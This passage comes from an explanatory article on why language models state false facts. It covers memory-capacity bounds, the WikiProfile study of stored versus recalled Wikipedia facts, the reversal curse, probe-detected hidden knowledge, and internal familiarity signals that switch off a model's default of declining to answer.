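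*Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) extends Guo and Li's setting to a model that learns rules as well as separate facts. If the model has stored the facts that Alice's father is Bob and Bob's mother is Carol, it can use a rule about family relations to infer that Carol is Alice's grandmother. One rule can replace many stored facts, but the rule also takes up memory.

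They divide the information that a model keeps from its training text into three parts, namely rules, separate facts, and traces of which examples happened to be in the text. Suppose the total is C bits, rules take at least C_rule, and traces take at least C_gen. If the model accepts all n separate facts as true, then

false-positive rate ≥ 2^(−(C − C_rule − C_gen)/n)

With 10 million bits for a million facts, the minimum share of false claims the model accepts is just under 0.1 percent, the same as for the filter. If rules take up 2 million of those bits, 8 bits remain per fact, and the minimum rises to 0.4 percent. The model would then accept four times as many false claims, even though it had learned the rules correctly.

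Xu and colleagues tested this in practice by training small models on invented networks of relations. They kept the number of training facts constant and raised the number of rules from 16 to 256 and then to 6,400. For a model of a given size, more rules led to more false claims about the separate facts, though larger models did better. They did not measure how memory was split between rules and facts, so the experiment supports the direction of the effect but not the formula.

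### How much of this applies to Wikipedia

The theorems about rare facts explain little about errors on Wikipedia, because they predict errors about facts that the training text lacks. Kalai and Vempala say there is no statistical reason for a pretrained model to hallucinate on facts that tend to appear more than once. They give the example of book and article titles, which models were well known for inventing, and suggest that limited capacity may be the cause.

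These theorems do apply to any Wikipedia page that a developer leaves out, unless its facts also appear elsewhere in the training data. Olmo 3's developers left out more than a third of their Wikipedia and Wikibooks documents. But if a model trained on every article, the theorems can't explain an error rate like GPT-4o's 45 percent on short Wikipedia questions.

Repeating the articles doesn't change this. After three passes over Wikipedia, the model has seen every fact in it at least three times, but it has seen no facts that Wikipedia lacks. The Good–Turing estimate assumes independent samples, so researchers have to count how many facts appear only once before the articles are repeated. Chang and colleagues found that real models also forget much of what they see once. A fact seen once may therefore be as hard to recall as a missing one. This forgetting is a weakness of training that the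 ideal model in Kalai and Vempala's proof doesn't have.

The memory theorems are more relevant because they predict errors even when the training text contains every fact. How many errors they explain depends on the size of the model. Semnani and colleagues' figures on contradictions imply that English Wikipedia contains about 2.4 billion facts. Storing each in 8.5 bits, enough for a day and month of birth, would take about 20 billion bits in total.

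Allen-Zhu and Li measured a storage capacity of 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, a 7-billion-parameter model can store 14 billion bits, and it needs some of that space for things other than Wikipedia. A trillion-parameter model can store 2 trillion bits, or 100 billion if unhelpful training text cuts its capacity 20-fold. On this rough estimate, small models don't have enough memory for Wikipedia, but the largest ones may.

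Guo and Li point out that the memory a model devotes to facts may be far smaller. Grammar, reasoning and other reusable patterns reduce the training error more than any single fact does, so a model tends to learn them first. When they trained Qwen3.5-2B through a small set of added parameters, it stored only about 0.17 to 0.27 bits per added parameter. No comparable figure seems to exist for the Wikipedia facts in a commercial model, so nobody can yet say what share of its errors comes from compression.

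### What changes if a model can abstain

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, contrary to what other researchers and journalists have argued. They describe a system that answers questions from a database or with a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. This system never hallucinates, but it isn't calibrated, because its output looks nothing like ordinary text. Kalai and Vempala had already cautioned that their theorem doesn't make hallucination inevitable, since post-training can reduce it while making the model somewhat less calibrated.

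A base model can also output "I don't know", which counts as a valid answer in the 2025 theorem. But a calibrated base model does so only about as often as such answers appear in its training text, and web pages rarely name a person and then state that the person's birthday is unknown. Post-training can make a model abstain more often. Kalai and colleagues attribute the remaining guessing to tests that reward it (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version in *Nature*).

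The memory theorems also leave room for abstention. Guo and Li found that accepting false claims is the best strategy under a logarithmic penalty, which is unlimited for a model that gives a true fact zero confidence. A model that may forget some facts faces a different trade-off. If it accepts a share α of the true facts and has R bits of memory per fact, Xu and colleagues prove that

false-positive rate ≥ 2^(−(R + h(α))/α)

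where h is the same function as in the formula for D. The table gives the minimum for 10 bits per fact.

| True facts accepted | Lowest possible false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 1,024 |
| 90% | about 1 in 3,200 |
| 50% | about 1 in 4.2 million |

A model that forgets half its facts can use the freed memory to store the rest more precisely, and it could then accept about 4,000 times fewer false claims. Limited memory therefore doesn't force a model to state falsehoods, but avoiding them means declining some questions whose answers were in the training text. These rates are the best any method could achieve, and ordinary training may do much worse.

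All these theorems also assume that a model can use everything in its memory. In Wang and colleagues' bound, for example, an exactly stored answer adds nothing to the minimum error rate, however the user words the question. A real model may have stored the fact that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk and still answer "the Stone Roses".

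## Facts that are stored but cannot be recalled

Limited memory can't explain a model's error about a fact stored in its weights. To find out how common such errors are, Calderon and colleagues built WikiProfile, a set of questions that tests each fact in several ways. They conclude that the best models have stored nearly all the facts in the set, and that most of these models' errors are failures of recall.

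### Ten questions about each fact

Calderon and colleagues took the opening paragraphs of 10,000 Wikipedia articles and used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to pick out names, dates and other items that would be hard to guess from the text before them. Gemini also wrote questions about these items. The researchers dropped a fact if a web search turned up more than one answer to any of its questions. They ended up with 2,150 facts and ten questions about each.

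One of them is the fact about Bobby Paterson and Love and Money. In the source text, his name comes right after the words "along with bassist". The ten questions are:

- **Two with the source text.** One stops just before "Bobby Paterson" and leaves the model to continue. The other gives the same passage and then asks for the bassist's name.
- **Two direct questions.** These ask for the bassist without giving the passage, in two different wordings.
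- **Two reverse questions.** These name Paterson and ask for the band, again in two wordings.
- **Four multiple-choice questions.** These repeat the direct and reverse questions with four options each.

Thirteen models from Google and OpenAI answered every question eight times with thinking and eight times without, and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the answers. If c answers to a question are correct and i are incorrect, the model's grade on that question is

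g = c/(c + i)

The grade leaves out refusals and partly correct answers. A model *encodes* a fact if g is above one half on at least one of the two questions with the source text, answered without thinking. It *knows* the fact if g is above one half on all four direct and reverse questions. Combining the two tests gives five profiles:

- **Direct recall:** the model encodes the fact and knows it without thinking.
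- **Recall with thinking:** it encodes the fact but knows it only with thinking.
- **Recall failure:** it encodes the fact but doesn't know it, even with thinking.
- **Encoding failure:** it neither encodes nor knows the fact.
- **Inference without encoding:** it doesn't encode the fact but knows it with thinking, perhaps by working it out from other facts.

### What the models stored and what they recalled

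The table gives the percentage of facts in each profile for five of the models.

| Model | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Recall failure | Encoding failure | Inference without encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 6.8 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 23.1 | 0.5 |
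| Gemma 3 1B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 85.2 | 0.5 |

Gemini 3 Pro encoded 98 percent of the facts and GPT-5 encoded 95 percent. Without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro had encoded but failed to recall 26 percent of all the facts, and GPT-5 34 percent. With thinking, those figures fell to 11 and 12 percent. In models trained to think, thinking recovered between 40 and 65 percent of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, and less than 20 percent of the facts they had not encoded.

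As models grow, the main cause of failure shifts from encoding to recall. Encoding failures account for 87 percent of the facts that Gemma 3 1B, a model with a billion parameters, doesn't know even with thinking. For Gemini 3 Pro, recall failures account for 87 percent. Between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, encoding failures fell from 85 to 23 percent, while recall failures rose from 13 to 32 percent because a larger model stores more facts that it can fail to recall.

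Rare facts are harder to recall. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most-viewed 20 percent of pages with facts from the least-viewed 20 percent. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5 percent of the popular facts and 94.5 percent of the rare ones, a difference of 5 percentage points. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 84.6 percent of the popular ones and 63.3 percent of the rare ones, a difference of 21 points.

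Twelve of the thirteen models also did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones. GPT-5, for example, answered the direct questions for 82.9 percent of its encoded facts and the reverse questions for 74 percent. With multiple choice, however, nine models did better on the reverse questions, and the other four did about equally well in both directions.

These results come from the first paragraphs of articles, which other websites are especially likely to copy or paraphrase. A detail from deep inside a long article probably appears less often in the training data, so the models may have encoded fewer than 95 percent of such details.

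### How much of the gap comes from the scoring

The test for encoding a fact is easier than the test for knowing it, because a model needs to pass only one of two questions for the first but all four for the second. Suppose a model has a 90 percent chance of passing each question, independently of the others, and has no particular trouble with recall. It would score 99 percent on encoding (1 − 0.1²) and 66 percent on knowing (0.9⁴). Those scores look similar to the ones Calderon and colleagues report for the best models.

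Questions about the same fact aren't independent, though. If they were, GPT-5 would have to pass each question 78 percent of the time to encode 95.3 percent of the facts, and it would then know only 38 percent of all the facts, but it knew 62 percent. At the opposite extreme, where a model passes either all the questions about a fact or none of them, the scoring rules would create no gap between the facts encoded and the facts known. The true effect is somewhere between these extremes, but the published scores don't show where.

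Much of the gap comes from requiring the model to answer in both directions. Of the facts that GPT-5 encoded, it failed the direct questions for 17 percent and the reverse questions for 26 percent. It failed in at least one direction for about 35 percent and in both directions for about 8 percent. Someone who asks a single question will therefore see a recall failure less often than the overall rate of a third.

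Calderon and colleagues checked whether setting the passing grade at one half affected their results. Other thresholds, including 0.99, changed the percentages but not the general pattern. The objection remains, because the model still needs one pass out of two for one test and four out of four for the other.

The contrast between 5 points and 21 doesn't prove that rarity harms recall more than storage, because the two figures come from different scoring rules. A one-in-two rule shrinks differences between groups that both score near 100 percent, while a four-in-four rule enlarges them. If all questions were independent, Gemini 3 Pro's encoding scores would imply that it knew about 75 percent of the popular facts and 34 percent of the rare ones, a larger gap than the real one. Still, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall more than a third of the rare facts that it could complete in their original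 context.

The finding that reverse questions are harder than direct ones is safer, because the same rule applies to both. A model has to answer two direct questions or two reverse ones correctly, and both pairs concern the same facts. Selecting encoded facts might still favor the direct questions, because they have the same answers as the questions with source text. But when Calderon and colleagues included all the facts, encoded or not, reverse questions were still harder. To check whether reverse questions simply asked for harder kinds of answer, they also compared people with people, places with places and so on, and found the same difference.

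Recognition is harder to interpret, because a model can choose the right option by eliminating the others. One multiple-choice question asks which band Bobby Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again, and one of the options is "Friends Again", which the question itself rules out. A model guessing at random among four options would reach the passing grade only about 3 percent of the time, so luck explains few of the passes, but partial knowledge could explain more.

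The facts that models recover by thinking are the best evidence for a recall problem. The same four-in-four rule applies with and without thinking, and thinking adds no information from outside the model. If GPT-5 answers all four questions only after thinking, its weights must have contained either the fact or enough to infer it. The profile percentages make the models look slightly better than they are, because thinking makes some answers worse and a fact counts as known if the model knows it either with or without thinking.

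### Whether the passage gives the answer away

Classifying the failures that remain with thinking as recall failures rests on a different assumption, that a model has a fact in its weights if it can complete a passage with it. The passages have a median length of 100 words. A passage about a politician's career could narrow the year of an election to two or three possibilities, and a model might then guess correctly. A model is much less likely to guess "Bobby Paterson" from a description of a Glasgow band.

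To limit guessing, Calderon and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Pro to reject answers that were trivial or easy to guess, and they turned thinking off to make answers harder to infer. Given the same passages, the smallest Gemma model completed only 14 percent of the facts, so most answers aren't obvious from the text alone. However, a stronger model is better at guessing. A more direct check would use similar passages about invented people, or about events after the model's training ended, and count how many answers the model still got right.

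Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tested a much smaller hint in *On the Tip of the Tongue*. They gave 16 open models, with 270 million to 72 billion parameters, the first token of the right answer and had each model complete the answer. To avoid giving away whole answers, they counted only answers at least two tokens long. The first token corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors on three sets of English questions. A random first token lowered accuracy.

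Even one token of the answer may allow a guess. If the answer is an Olympic host city and begins with "P", a model could say "Paris" without knowing when the city held the Games. So Sok and colleagues also gave four of the models a wrong start, such as "L" for London, that belonged to the same type of answer and that the model had originally assigned about the same probability as the right one. The models continued the right start more confidently than the wrong one on 60 to 67 percent of the questions, compared with 50 percent expected by chance.

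The models therefore had some knowledge of answers they hadn't produced. But they were more confident in the wrong start on at least a third of the questions, so some of the corrections were probably informed guesses. In another comparison, without hints, Llama 3.1 70B wrote out its reasoning 16 times for each question. At least one attempt was right for 62 percent of the errors that the first token had corrected, compared with 47 percent of all its errors.

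Neither study can determine exactly how many of the answers were guesses. In WikiProfile, at least, guessing would have to be very common to overturn the main result. If a tenth of the facts counted as encoded in GPT-5 were counted only because of lucky guesses, the model would still have stored about 86 percent of the set, far more than the 62 percent it could recall without thinking.

### Memorizing a biography without learning to answer questions

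A model can complete a sentence but fail to answer a simple question about it. Allen-Zhu and Li produced this effect deliberately in an earlier paper from the series that measured storage capacity. They wrote six-sentence biographies of 100,000 invented people. One was Anya Briar Forger, born on October 2, 1996, in Princeton, who studied at MIT and worked for Meta.

They pretrained small models on the biographies, then trained them further on questions and answers about half of the people. They tested the models on the same kinds of questions about the other half, whose biographies the models had already memorized. When each person had a single biography, the models predicted the first token of each fact in the text more than 99 percent of the time but answered only 9.7 percent of the questions correctly. A model with 682 million parameters, trained 1,350 times on each biography, also failed.

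Varying the training text made the facts available. These are the results for a model with 124 million parameters:

| Biographies of each person | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One biography | 9.7% |
| Five different wordings, with the facts in the same order | 41% |
| The same sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five different wordings, each in a different order | 96.6% |

To see why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained probes, which are simple classifiers that try to read a piece of information from the numbers inside a model as it processes text. If the model had connected Forger directly with Meta, a probe should be able to find her employer as soon as the model had processed her name. When the model was trained on one biography per person, the probe succeeded only about 2 percent of the time at that point, but almost every time just before the employer appeared in the text.

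The model had apparently learned a connection such as "the person born on October 2, 1996, who studied at MIT, works at Meta". That is enough to recite the biography, but not to answer a question that gives only Forger's name, without the birth date and university. With five varied biographies, those details no longer appeared in a fixed order before the employer, so the name became the most reliable clue. The probe could find the employer from the name almost every time.

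The results for birth dates support this explanation. The birth date always came straight after the name in the single biographies, and the models answered 33 percent of the birth-date questions correctly, a far higher share than for most other facts.

Bobby Paterson's name may be stored in a similar way. In the Wikipedia passage, his name comes after Glasgow, 1985 and the names of the three other founders. A model that has mostly read copies of this passage might need several of those clues to produce his name. Many biographies of Oasis tell the band's story in different orders, so answering a question about Oasis depends less on the question matching any one of them. This would explain why models have more trouble recalling facts from rarely viewed pages.

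Real models aren't likely to fail as completely as the ones in this experiment. Allen-Zhu and Li found that training on varied biographies of some people also improved answers about people with only one biography. Adding questions to pretraining raised accuracy on people with a single biography to 86.6 percent. Web text contains plenty of questions and many varied accounts of famous people, so a commercial model has probably learned to connect facts with names much better than these small models did.

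Allen-Zhu and Li reworded the training text, which is different from rewording a question. WikiProfile has two wordings of every direct and reverse question, one close to Wikipedia's and one more conversational. In 104 comparisons between these wordings, Calderon and colleagues found no significant differences. Rewording a question is therefore unlikely to help much, at least if the new wording adds no information. Adding details from the original passage might help more.

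### Varied contexts without more exposures

Facts that appear in more contexts usually also appear more often. *Facts in Stats* (Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis, 2025) separated the number of contexts from frequency by training tiny models on 100 pairs of symbols standing for facts, placed inside ten kinds of random background sequence. All the pairs appeared about equally often, but the number of backgrounds each pair appeared in ranged from one to nine.

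When each pair appeared in only one kind of background, the models learned to complete it there almost perfectly. But in some versions of the experiment, they still failed in the other backgrounds after 30,000 training steps, so more exposures in the same context didn't make the fact generally available. When the facts always occupied the same positions in a sequence, the models could use position to find them, and low variety only slowed learning a little.

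After 3,000 training steps, the models that had seen each pair in a moderate number of backgrounds did best, but the models with the most variety had caught up by 16,000 steps. This delay could make a rare fact harder to learn if its few exposures were all worded differently, since the model might not get enough training to learn what they had in common.

The models were large enough to learn the facts in a general form, but they didn't do so when trained on repetitive data. Behnia and colleagues traced the problem mainly to the layers that turn tokens into numbers and the layers that turn the results back into token probabilities. Copying both sets of layers from a model trained on varied data improved recall in new backgrounds, while copying only one set did not. The backgrounds were random symbols with no meaning, so the numbers of steps are weak evidence of how many paraphrases a Wikipedia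 fact needs.

### The reversal curse

Changing the order of a fact can make it even harder for a model to recall than changing its context. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 additional training on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*", with 30 paraphrases of each, all with the name and description in the same order.

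When the training text put the description before the name, GPT-3 supplied the right name 96.7 percent of the time when given the description. When the text put the name first, it supplied the right description 50 percent of the time when given the name. When questions reversed the order of the training text, accuracy was 0.1 percent or lower. On these reversed questions, the model gave the right name no higher a probability than a random name from the training set, so there was no sign that it had learned the reverse connection at all.

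The effect is weaker for real facts. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it was right 79 percent of the time. It could, for instance, name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer. When they asked for the famous child of each parent it had named correctly, GPT-4 succeeded for only 33 percent of the parents, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. Some of the failures may have come from training that discouraged it from discussing private individuals, but Llama models without such training also did much better at naming the parents than the children.

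The cause is what pretraining rewards. As *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains, a sentence of the form "A is B" trains a model to predict B after A, but doesn't directly train it to predict A after B. Answering the Boardwalk question requires the second kind of prediction, from the club to the band.

*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves this for a simplified model. One block of the model's weights connects A to B, and a separate block would have to connect B to A. Training only on statements that go from A to B leaves the second block at zero, so when the model is given B, the right answer, A, gets the same score as the wrong ones.

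More data helps only if it contains the fact in both orders. A few words and names are very common and most are rare, a pattern that roughly follows Zipf's law. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that the problem therefore persists even with trillions of training tokens, because some facts will always be too rare to appear in both orders. They trained models on each text twice, once as written and once with the words reversed but names left intact, which greatly improved answers to reversed questions.

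The web already provides some of this variety for popular facts. Articles about Manchester clubs mention the Boardwalk before Oasis, while biographies of the band mention Oasis first. That may be why GPT-5's scores on direct and reverse questions in WikiProfile differed by only 9 points.

A model needs only the forward connection to answer a reverse question with options, though Calderon and colleagues interpret their multiple-choice results as evidence that models have learned the connection in both directions and merely fail to recall it in one. If "Oasis" is among the options, the model can use the forward connection from Oasis to the Boardwalk and match it to the question. Without options, it would have to come up with Oasis itself.

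Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, also give reasons to doubt that models store a single two-way fact. They studied training methods that hide words throughout a sentence and make the model fill them in. These methods improved answers to reversed questions only when training required the model to predict the name it would later be asked for. Probes of the trained models suggested that the two directions were stored as separate entries. A model can therefore fail to answer a reversed question because it never learned the fact in that direction, even though it learned it in the other.

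The distinction between storage and recall is therefore less clear than the comparison with shelves and keys suggests. By WikiProfile's definition, GPT-5 has encoded the Boardwalk fact if it can complete the original passage. If it has learned to get from Oasis to the Boardwalk but not from the Boardwalk to Oasis, that definition makes the gap a failure of recall, but fixing it may still require more training.

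### Right answers that a model almost never gives

Another way to look for stored facts is to examine the model's internal state while it processes possible answers. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) did this for three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using about 1,700 questions about people's spouses, product manufacturers, musicians' record labels and book authors.

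For each question, they collected 1,000 answers from the model and added the right answer if it was missing. They then scored every answer and measured knowledge as

K = (correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all such pairs)

Gekhman and colleagues compared external and internal scores for the answers. External scores used only the model's output probabilities, either for producing the answer or for calling it true. The internal score came from a probe of the model's state after it had processed the question and answer. If K is higher with the internal score, the model has what they call hidden knowledge.

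One question was which company made the Volvo B58. The answer is Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.012. The candidates were two acceptable answers and four wrong ones, which make eight pairs of one acceptable and one wrong answer. By the model's probability of producing each answer, "Volvo" ranked above three wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" above none, so K was 3/8. The probe scored both acceptable answers above all four wrong ones, for a K of 1, even though "Volvo Buses" never appeared in the 1,000 answers.

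Across the three models, K was on average 40 percent higher with the probe than with the best external score. The difference was 57 percent for Gemma and 14 percent for Llama. For 7 to 9 percent of the questions, depending on how Gekhman and colleagues counted, the probe ranked the right answer first even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts.

Generating more answers therefore isn't enough to recover these facts. When the models chose the most probable token at each step, they got 21.2 percent of the questions right. Picking the answer the probe scored highest out of 1,000 raised that to 23.7 percent. Accuracy reached 32 percent when the researchers added the right answer wherever it was missing, but in normal use the right answer isn't known in advance.

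The probe could overestimate what the models know. Gekhman and colleagues trained it on other questions. The correct examples were answers that the model normally gave, and the incorrect ones were generated with more randomness. They later added right answers from Wikidata, which were in a standard form. If the probe had learned to give high scores to ordinary, well-formed names, it might rank these answers highly whether or not the model knew the fact. Adding well-formed wrong names from Wikidata would help test this.

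Even so, some of the same difference appeared without a probe. For every model and type of question, asking the model whether an answer was true ranked the answers better than its probability of producing them did. Calderon and colleagues suggest that much hidden knowledge may consist of facts that a model can produce in a more helpful context. The Volvo question fits that description, since a passage about buses would make the BMW engine a less likely association.

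### Weakly learned or out of reach

Recognizing an answer is easier than producing one, so a model that has learned a fact only weakly may recognize it but be unable to recall it. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, tracked eight open models as they learned 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models consistently learned to judge whether a proposed answer was right before they could give the answer themselves. At some stages they judged proposed answers well above chance but almost never produced the right answer themselves.

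When Davidson and colleagues continued training on unrelated facts, the models forgot in the opposite order, quickly losing the ability to produce the answers but recognizing them for longer. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) reports a similar pattern after additional training on a specialist subject. One model's score on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, fell from 65 to 44 percent, while its multiple-choice scores stayed about the same or rose slightly. However, the multiple-choice tests covered different facts, so this doesn't show that the model still recognized the answers it could no longer give.

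Davidson and colleagues also found signs that GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash learn to recognize a fact before they can recall it. They asked the models for stock-market closing prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. When the web had little coverage of a number, the models could neither recall nor recognize it. With more coverage they could recognize it, and with even more they could recall it. If so, a model that recognizes a fact but can't recall it may just need to see it more often in training.

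A model that recognizes the right answer may also accept a wrong one. When Davidson and colleagues changed the answer to an invented fact and trained the models on the new version, the models gave the new answer but accepted both the old and new answers as true. Similarly, accepting "Oasis" as the answer to the Boardwalk question would be little evidence that a model knows the answer if it also accepted "the Stone Roses".

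Weak learning and failed recall are compatible explanations. A fact that appears only a few times in training may leave a connection that works only when the prompt contains many clues from the original text, and repeating the fact in varied wording would strengthen that connection. But extra training isn't always necessary. When GPT-5 could think first, it correctly answered all four questions about another fifth of the WikiProfile facts, using the same weights.

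## How a familiar name can set off a false answer

Recognizing a subject is different from knowing a particular fact about it. Someone who knows every Oasis album may not know where the band first played, and will usually admit it when asked. A language model that doesn't know either may still name a club. Studies of the activity inside models suggest one reason is that a familiar name can switch off a model's tendency to decline to answer, even when the model can't recall the fact.

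### Internal signals for known and unknown names

A language model represents each token it processes as a long list of numbers, which changes from layer to layer. Researchers treat this internal state as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions and look for meaningful directions there. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for them with sparse autoencoders, which approximate each state as the sum of a few directions from a large collection.

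They asked two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A subject counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They dropped the cases in between. For each direction, they computed a separation score:

s = share of known subjects that activate it − share of unknown subjects that activate it

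They chose the direction that most reliably separated known from unknown subjects across all four types, and reversed the subtraction to find a direction for unknown subjects. In the smaller model, the "known" direction was active for Michael Jordan and the film *12 Angry Men*, and the "unknown" direction for the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and a nonexistent film, "20 Angry Men".

To test whether these directions affect answers, the researchers added a multiple of one to the model's state while it processed a question, a technique called steering. With the "unknown" direction added, the chat version of Gemma 2 2B declined almost all of 100 questions about unknown subjects. Adding the "known" direction made it decline slightly less often. In one case, it made up an answer about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had declined to discuss without steering. The effects were weaker in Gemma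 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

The added vectors were about twice as large as the model's whole state in those layers, so steering is better evidence of what the directions can do than of what they normally do. In a test that avoids this problem, Ferrando and colleagues altered the weights so that the model could no longer use the "unknown" direction, and it declined to answer far less often.

The same signal also affects recall. Some of the model's attention heads carry facts from a subject's name to the place where the answer begins. These heads gave less attention to unknown names, and adding the "unknown" direction reduced their attention even to known ones.

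A model can get two facts about a player right and still be wrong about his birthplace, so the "known" direction doesn't reliably show whether it will get a particular fact right. Ferrando and colleagues therefore also looked for a direction that separated right answers from wrong ones before the model started to answer. The best one they found in an earlier Gemma model had an AUROC of 0.73. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect direction would score 1.

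### Declining by default

In a 2025 study of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic found that the model declines to answer by default, and that a familiar name turns this default off. The researchers tested Haiku with an unfamiliar name by asking which sport Michael Batkin plays. Haiku declined to answer as an assistant, but when it was only continuing a text, it supplied "pickleball", a reasonable guess because the next word in such a sentence is nearly always a sport.

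The researchers traced the refusal to a group of internal features they labeled "can't answer", which were active by default whenever someone asked the assistant a question. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known subjects suppressed them, and Haiku answered "basketball". When the researchers activated the features for known subjects during the Batkin question, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, such as chess.

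This mechanism can fail when a model recognizes a name but can't recall the fact. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. It declined to answer the same question about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher. Karpathy's name had weakly activated the features for known subjects. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, Haiku declined to answer about him too.

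The explanation is incomplete. Activating the features for unfamiliar names did not make Haiku decline the question about Michael Jordan, and the interventions that did work were much stronger than the model's normal activity.

### Familiarity comes in degrees

Gemma 2 and Claude 3.5 Haiku date from 2024. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) looked for a similar signal in twelve newer models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Brzezinka asked the models about 1,200 real Polish athletes, writers, musicians and cities, and about 240 invented ones. The real ones were divided into ten groups by how often people viewed their Polish Wikipedia pages. A probe used each model's internal state at the end of the question to score how familiar the subject seemed.

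The scores separated real subjects from invented ones in all four model families. Among real subjects, the scores clearly tracked popularity only in models with extra training on Polish text. The correlation with page views averaged between 0.28 and 0.57 for most of these models, compared with at most 0.11 for Gemma 4 and Qwen3. Extra Polish training raised the correlation from 0.10 to 0.28 in a 12-billion-parameter model and from 0.19 to 0.36 in an 8-billion-parameter model. This suggests that exposure to a subject's name, or to the language it appears in, makes the scores track popularity more closely.

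A familiarity signal doesn't guarantee that a model will decline to answer. Qwen3-14B's internal states distinguished real subjects from invented ones, but it still answered questions about obscure subjects. Even for the most popular group of subjects, only 16 percent of its answers were right. Only Gemma 4 12B declined on its own. Steering its familiarity signal down raised its refusal rate on well-known subjects from 24 to 100 percent, and steering it up lowered the rate on unknown subjects from 73 percent to zero. Whether a model uses the signal seems to depend on its post-training.

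### Some questions make guessing easier

Familiarity can't fully explain false answers, because models also invent facts about subjects that don't exist. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the kind of fact requested affects hallucination. They asked four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters for 15 kinds of fact, such as a landmark's country or a company's chief executive. The subjects, such as Tedoso Hall and Dalete Systems, were made up, so the models should have declined to answer every time.

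For some kinds of fact, one linear formula converts the model's state for almost any subject into roughly its state for the answer. Lu and colleagues fitted such a formula, ô = Ws + b, to real facts of each kind. Here s is the subject's state, o is the state for the true answer, and ô is the prediction. On real facts that they had held back, they measured

Δcos = average of [cos(ô, o) − cos(s, o)]

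where cos is 1 if two states point in the same direction. A higher Δcos means that the formula works better. In the examples they give, it was 0.94 for a landmark's country and 0.62 for a company's chief executive.

The models invented answers more often for the more linear kinds of fact, with correlations from 0.58 to 0.84. This is possibly because the formula produces a country for any name that looks like a landmark, including Tedoso Hall, so the model always has a plausible answer. A chief executive's name is harder to produce this way.

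The correlation of 0.58 is based on only 15 kinds of fact, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.84. Countries and constellations also come from short lists, which makes them easier to guess than names. Linearity still helped predict invented answers when Lu and colleagues accounted for how concentrated the possible answers were, but they did not steer the models to test whether linearity caused the invented answers.

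On the questions about real subjects that they answered, the models were more accurate for linear kinds of fact. But their wrong answers on these facts were also more likely to be plausible, such as a real country but the wrong one. Readers are less likely to notice that kind of error.

### Stronger associations

A model can also produce a false answer because another fact dominates the one it needs. When asked for a famous singer in North Korea, one model named Kim Jong Un. "North Korea" had apparently outweighed "singer". Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) call this knowledge overshadowing in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*. It can happen when two groups of statements differ in only a few words, and those words determine the answer. If one group is much more common in training, the model may give that group's answer for both.

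Zhang and colleagues define two ratios:

- **P = m/n**, where m is the number of training statements in the common group and n the number in the rare group.
- **L = (shared tokens + distinguishing tokens) / distinguishing tokens.** In "A famous singer in North Korea is", they count "singer" as the one distinguishing token and the other six as shared, so L is 7.

They measure overshadowing as the rate at which a model gives the common answer to the rare question, divided by the rate at which it gives that answer to the common question. They call this R. To see how it changes, they trained models from scratch on artificial statements, varying P from 2 to 100, L from 1 to 100, and model size S from 160 million to 13 billion parameters. Changing one at a time, they found

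R = α log(P/P₀), R = β log(L/L₀) and R = γ log(S/S₀)

where the other symbols are constants. Every tenfold increase in P therefore adds the same amount to R. This can hold only over a limited range, because R can't keep growing once the model gives the common answer every time. Within the range tested, the formulas predicted the error rates of models fine-tuned on invented facts in ordinary language, with an average relative error of 8 percent.

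P is a ratio, so a fact can be common in absolute terms and still be overshadowed by a more common one. The theory can therefore help explain errors about familiar subjects, perhaps including the answer "the Stone Roses" to the Boardwalk question. Manchester, bands and clubs may be so strongly linked to the Stone Roses that the word "Boardwalk" has too little effect on the answer, even if many pages connect that club with Oasis.

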